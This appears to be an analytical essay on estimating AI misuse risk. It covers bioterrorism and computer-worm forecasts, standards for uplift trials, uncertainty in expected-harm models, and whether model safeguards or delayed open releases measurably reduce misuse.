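In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) converts a hypothetical trial result into a yearly risk. He supposes that AI enables an additional 10% of people with science degrees to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and that it helps to plan an attack. His model multiplies estimates of how many people could do it, how many would try, how many the authorities would stop, how often an attack would cause an epidemic and how many people would die.

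Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of a lone attacker starting an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, with a range of 0.15% to 13%. The number of people able to engineer a virus rises elevenfold, but the risk rises only sevenfold because he assumes that the newly capable people are less likely to attempt an attack than trained biologists. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no gain as large as he assumes, though it tested models from mid-2025.

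### Checking the forecasts

AI has already advanced faster than several forecasts predicted. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 people with strong forecasting records. Most of them expected AI to match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

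Something similar happened with computer worms, which are malicious programs that spread by themselves. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) asked experts and forecasters when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write the powerful exploits that a major worm needs. The experts' median answer was 2031, and the forecasters' was 2029. Both groups answered before Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late.

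Forecasts of harm are much harder to check. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute survey put the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% once AI matched the virologists. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher one, so ten epidemic-free years would be only weak evidence for the lower rate.

The worm forecasts are conditional. The median expert gave a 41% chance of a worm causing at least 10 billion dollars of damage in 2026 if AI provided the exploit-writing ability, about 3.5 times the chance without it. The question assumed open-weight models without safeguards. Halstead and Righetti did not think this condition had been met when they wrote, so a year without such a worm wouldn't count against the forecast.

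Their respondents may also have overestimated the harm. The median estimates of yearly worm damage without further AI progress were about 10 to 15 billion dollars, roughly ten times what past attacks imply. Halstead and Righetti find these estimates implausible. People can evidently expect AI capabilities to arrive later than they do and still overestimate the resulting damage, so correcting one error doesn't correct the other.

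### A standard for uplift trials

Vaccaro and colleagues want to improve the part of the calculation that experiments can measure. They propose that every trial compare people alone, the AI alone and people with the AI, which would show whether users add anything to what the model can do. For crimes too dangerous to test, researchers would choose harmless stand-ins and check that results on one task predict results on similar ones. They could then use benchmark scores to make estimates for new models between trials.

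Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm, so they want trials to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. They also want researchers to show that any effect is too small to matter before calling a model safe, instead of relying on the lack of a statistically significant difference.

Whether a trial is reassuring then depends heavily on which effects are considered too small to matter. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold gain as an example of the smallest effect of concern. The laboratory trial's estimate of 0.74 to 2.62 lies entirely below that, so the trial would count as reassuring. It would not if the limit were a doubling, which falls within the estimated range. A doubling seems the better limit for a common crime like fraud, where twice as many victims would be a very large change.

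Their suggested test for stand-in tasks is also lenient. It requires only that results on one task explain more than a quarter of the variation in results on similar tasks. Few trials are available for learning how benchmark scores relate to uplift.

### One test result, carried through

Even a perfect measure of uplift would settle only one factor in expected misuse. Suppose a trial finds that AI raises the chance of breaking into a small company from 2% to 4% per attempt. Given the trial's size, the true chance with AI could be anywhere from 2.5% to 6.4%. These numbers and the other ranges below are invented. The last column gives each factor's share of the uncertainty in the published figure.

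| Factor | Low | Central | High | Share of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders using AI | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 63% |
| Attempts per offender each year | 25 | 100 | 400 | 23% |
| Chance of success | 2.5% | 4% | 6.4% | 3% |
| Share detected | 10% | 20% | 40% | 6% |
| Share attributed to AI | 2.5% | 5% | 10% | 6% |

The central figures give 1,000 × 100 × 0.04 = 4,000 break-ins a year, of which 40 would appear in the statistics as AI-related.

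Multiplying all the low figures together would exaggerate the uncertainty, because the factors are unlikely to all be low at once. Let r be a factor's high figure divided by its low one. If each range is a 90% interval, the factors are independent, and errors are equally likely in either direction on a ratio scale, the ratio R for the whole product follows from

(ln R)² = (ln r₁)² + (ln r₂)² + …

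Each factor's share of the uncertainty is its term divided by the total. The estimated number of break-ins ranges from about 260 to 61,000, and the published figure from about 2 to 730.

A larger trial would do little to narrow the estimated number of break-ins. Even if it were large enough to establish that the chance of success was exactly 4%, the estimate would still range from 270 to 59,000. If investigators instead learned the number of offenders to within a factor of two either way, the range would shrink to between about 800 and 20,000.

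The number of offenders accounts for most of the uncertainty here because its assumed range is the widest. In the nine models by Murray and colleagues, no single factor accounted for most of the uncertainty. But the chances of success in those models were also expert estimates. A good trial can narrow the range for the chance of success while leaving the other factors as uncertain as before.

Some of the 4,000 break-ins would have happened without AI, so the increase due to AI is smaller than 4,000. If the same offenders would have made 100 attempts each without AI, 2,000 would have happened anyway. At 20 attempts each, the number would be 400.

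### Treating a test as a forecast

*Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) converts a model's answers directly into expected casualties. It applies the method to Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, with its safeguards weakened. For questions about the nerve agent sarin, it reports a score of 18.94 and a total of 568.17 expected casualties a year.

The forecast total is 30 times the score, and testing the model's answers can't establish whether that multiplier should be 30, 3 or close to zero, because it depends on how many people want to use sarin and would try to. The result is hundreds of casualties a year from one small model and one chemical. In the Maryland database, chemical agents of every kind killed about 31 people a year. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since casualties can include injuries, but a forecast that high needs evidence about attackers as well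 as about the model's answers.

A forecaster would do better to start with the existing rate of the crime and adjust it for AI. This makes the uncertain numbers explicit, so others can dispute them. The method doesn't work for crimes that have never happened, since multiplying zero by any uplift ratio still gives zero.

### Treating quiet as a refutation

The opposite error is to conclude from a lack of crime that the test was wrong. A model completed a simulated network attack in April 2026, and by July no wave of attacks had followed, but attacks rose two months later.

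A period with no visible rise in misuse is good evidence against a forecast of increased misuse only if the crime is common enough for an increase to be visible, offenders have had the tool long enough to use it, and investigators have been finding a steady share of cases. Coding help on the forums comes closest to meeting these conditions, though nobody has counted the victims. Biological attacks are too rare for an increase to be visible, and as of July 2026 offenders had not had agents long enough to use them in attacks.

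Even a quiet period that meets all three conditions may refute the forecast without refuting the test. A trial's finding that AI makes break-ins easier can be correct even if ransom payments stay flat because victims won't pay.

### When safeguards may have kept things quiet

A developer's response to a test can also prevent the harm the test predicted. If a developer sees an alarming result, adds filters and restricts access, and little misuse follows, the result may look exaggerated because the developer acted on it.

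Safeguards may be one reason that Anthropic found almost no misuse of Mythos. But anyone can credit safeguards for any period with little misuse, so the claim needs evidence from a test that could have shown they made no difference.

Blocked attempts are one kind of evidence about whether safeguards are keeping misuse low. If a company's filters stop many serious requests, the safeguards are holding back at least some demand. If hardly anyone makes such requests, the low rate of misuse probably has another cause. But the logs can't show how many people never tried because they expected a refusal.

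Investigators would also need to know what blocked users did next. If safeguards stop a share b of offenders and a share d of those succeed with another tool, the reduction in misuse is

b × (1 − d)

If 80% of offenders are blocked and half of those find another tool, misuse falls by 40%. If 90% of those blocked find another tool, it falls by only 8%. Anthropic's report gives examples of people taking refused requests to more permissive models, but not the share who did so.

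The release of an equally capable open-weight model is a better test of whether safeguards had been holding misuse down. If they had, misuse should rise soon after offenders get a version without safeguards, whereas it should change little if offenders had little use for the capability. The timing of the agent attacks in autumn 2026 fits the first prediction, though the spread of agent frameworks could also explain it.

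Developers could produce stronger evidence by introducing a new filter on different services at different times. If misuse fell first where the filter came first, and did not rise elsewhere, the filter would be the likely reason. Developers would have to choose the order for reasons unrelated to misuse, and investigators would have to look equally hard for misuse on every service.

Most of the evidence for biology is still opinion. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute survey put the yearly risk of a major epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. They lowered this to 0.4% if companies protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. They therefore expected these measures to remove about 89% of the added risk. The survey combined the two measures, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect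 of the AI safeguards.

### Acting on capability alone

Some developers and safety researchers think that a sufficiently alarming test result justifies safeguards before any misuse occurs. For example, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could meaningfully help novices create biological threats, but treated the model as if it could.

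SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* calls for independent testing of any model that the US government buys or deploys, and for liability protection for developers that submit their models and fix what the testers find. The main argument is that some mistakes can't be undone, and evidence of an epidemic would arrive too late to prevent it. Experts have also been slow to anticipate new capabilities.

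A safeguard can be worth its cost even if the risk estimate behind it is far too high. Righetti values the added risk in his scenario at about $100 billion a year, so a safeguard that removed a tenth of it would be worth about $10 billion a year. If he has overestimated the risk a hundredfold, the same safeguard would still be worth about $100 million a year, which may be more than it costs.

Critics can reply that this argument justifies too much, because almost any capability could contribute to some imaginable catastrophe. Researchers have spent a decade studying subtly altered images that fool computer vision, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of criminals using the sophisticated versions to cause harm. Safeguards also block legitimate users. A security team testing its own network asks many of the same questions as an attacker, so refusing both could leave networks less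 safe.

This objection works well against restricting everything that a test flags, but less well against restricting capabilities that could contribute to very large and irreversible harm. Developers can limit the downsides of restricting those capabilities by giving vetted users access. Halstead and Righetti asked about giving defenders a four-month head start. The median respondents thought it would reduce the risk of a major worm compared with immediate open release, though several doubted that four months would be enough.

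Developers also have to decide what to compare a new model with. OpenAI's threshold uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 20-person trial that compared the new model Beam with an existing one, Kimi K3, to estimate how much risk releasing Beam would add. If offenders can already use the older model, that comparison is closer to the choice they face. But if each new model gives 10% more help than the last, every release looks minor even though the tenth gives 2.6 times as much help as the starting point.

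### Waiting for evidence from the field

Others would wait for evidence of misuse before imposing burdensome restrictions. Studying real crimes can reveal bottlenecks that testing a model would not. Phishing seems to have fallen more because Freenom stopped offering free domain names than it rose because of ChatGPT, and police action against two ransomware gangs was probably a major reason that ransom payments fell in 2024. A government that spent its whole budget on making models refuse requests could miss cheaper ways to reduce the same crimes.

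Waiting for evidence of real misuse before responding works only when the harm is frequent, recoverable and well counted. Scams are frequent but poorly counted, and epidemics meet none of these conditions. Attacks run by AI agents are frequent enough to measure, but they went from a simulation to hundreds of real victims in less than five months, which leaves little time to notice a trend and agree on a response.

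Supporters of waiting can reply that some measures don't require choosing between the two positions. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) found AI's uplift in biology hard to quantify, yet many were confident that meaningful risk reduction was already achievable. Installing patches sooner and screening DNA orders would reduce harm whether or not the people causing it use AI.

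If a model could help someone start an epidemic, a strong capability result should be enough to justify delaying its open release, because nobody can reverse the release and evidence from the field may not come in time. For scams and ordinary hacking, a test result is a good reason to start measuring actual misuse, and those measurements should determine how much to restrict the model.

Attacks by agents are the hard case because they can spread quickly, but victims can recover from most of them. Governments could decide in advance how large an increase in these attacks would trigger new restrictions, rather than start debating it after attacks rise. That would require them to publish regular counts of such attacks.
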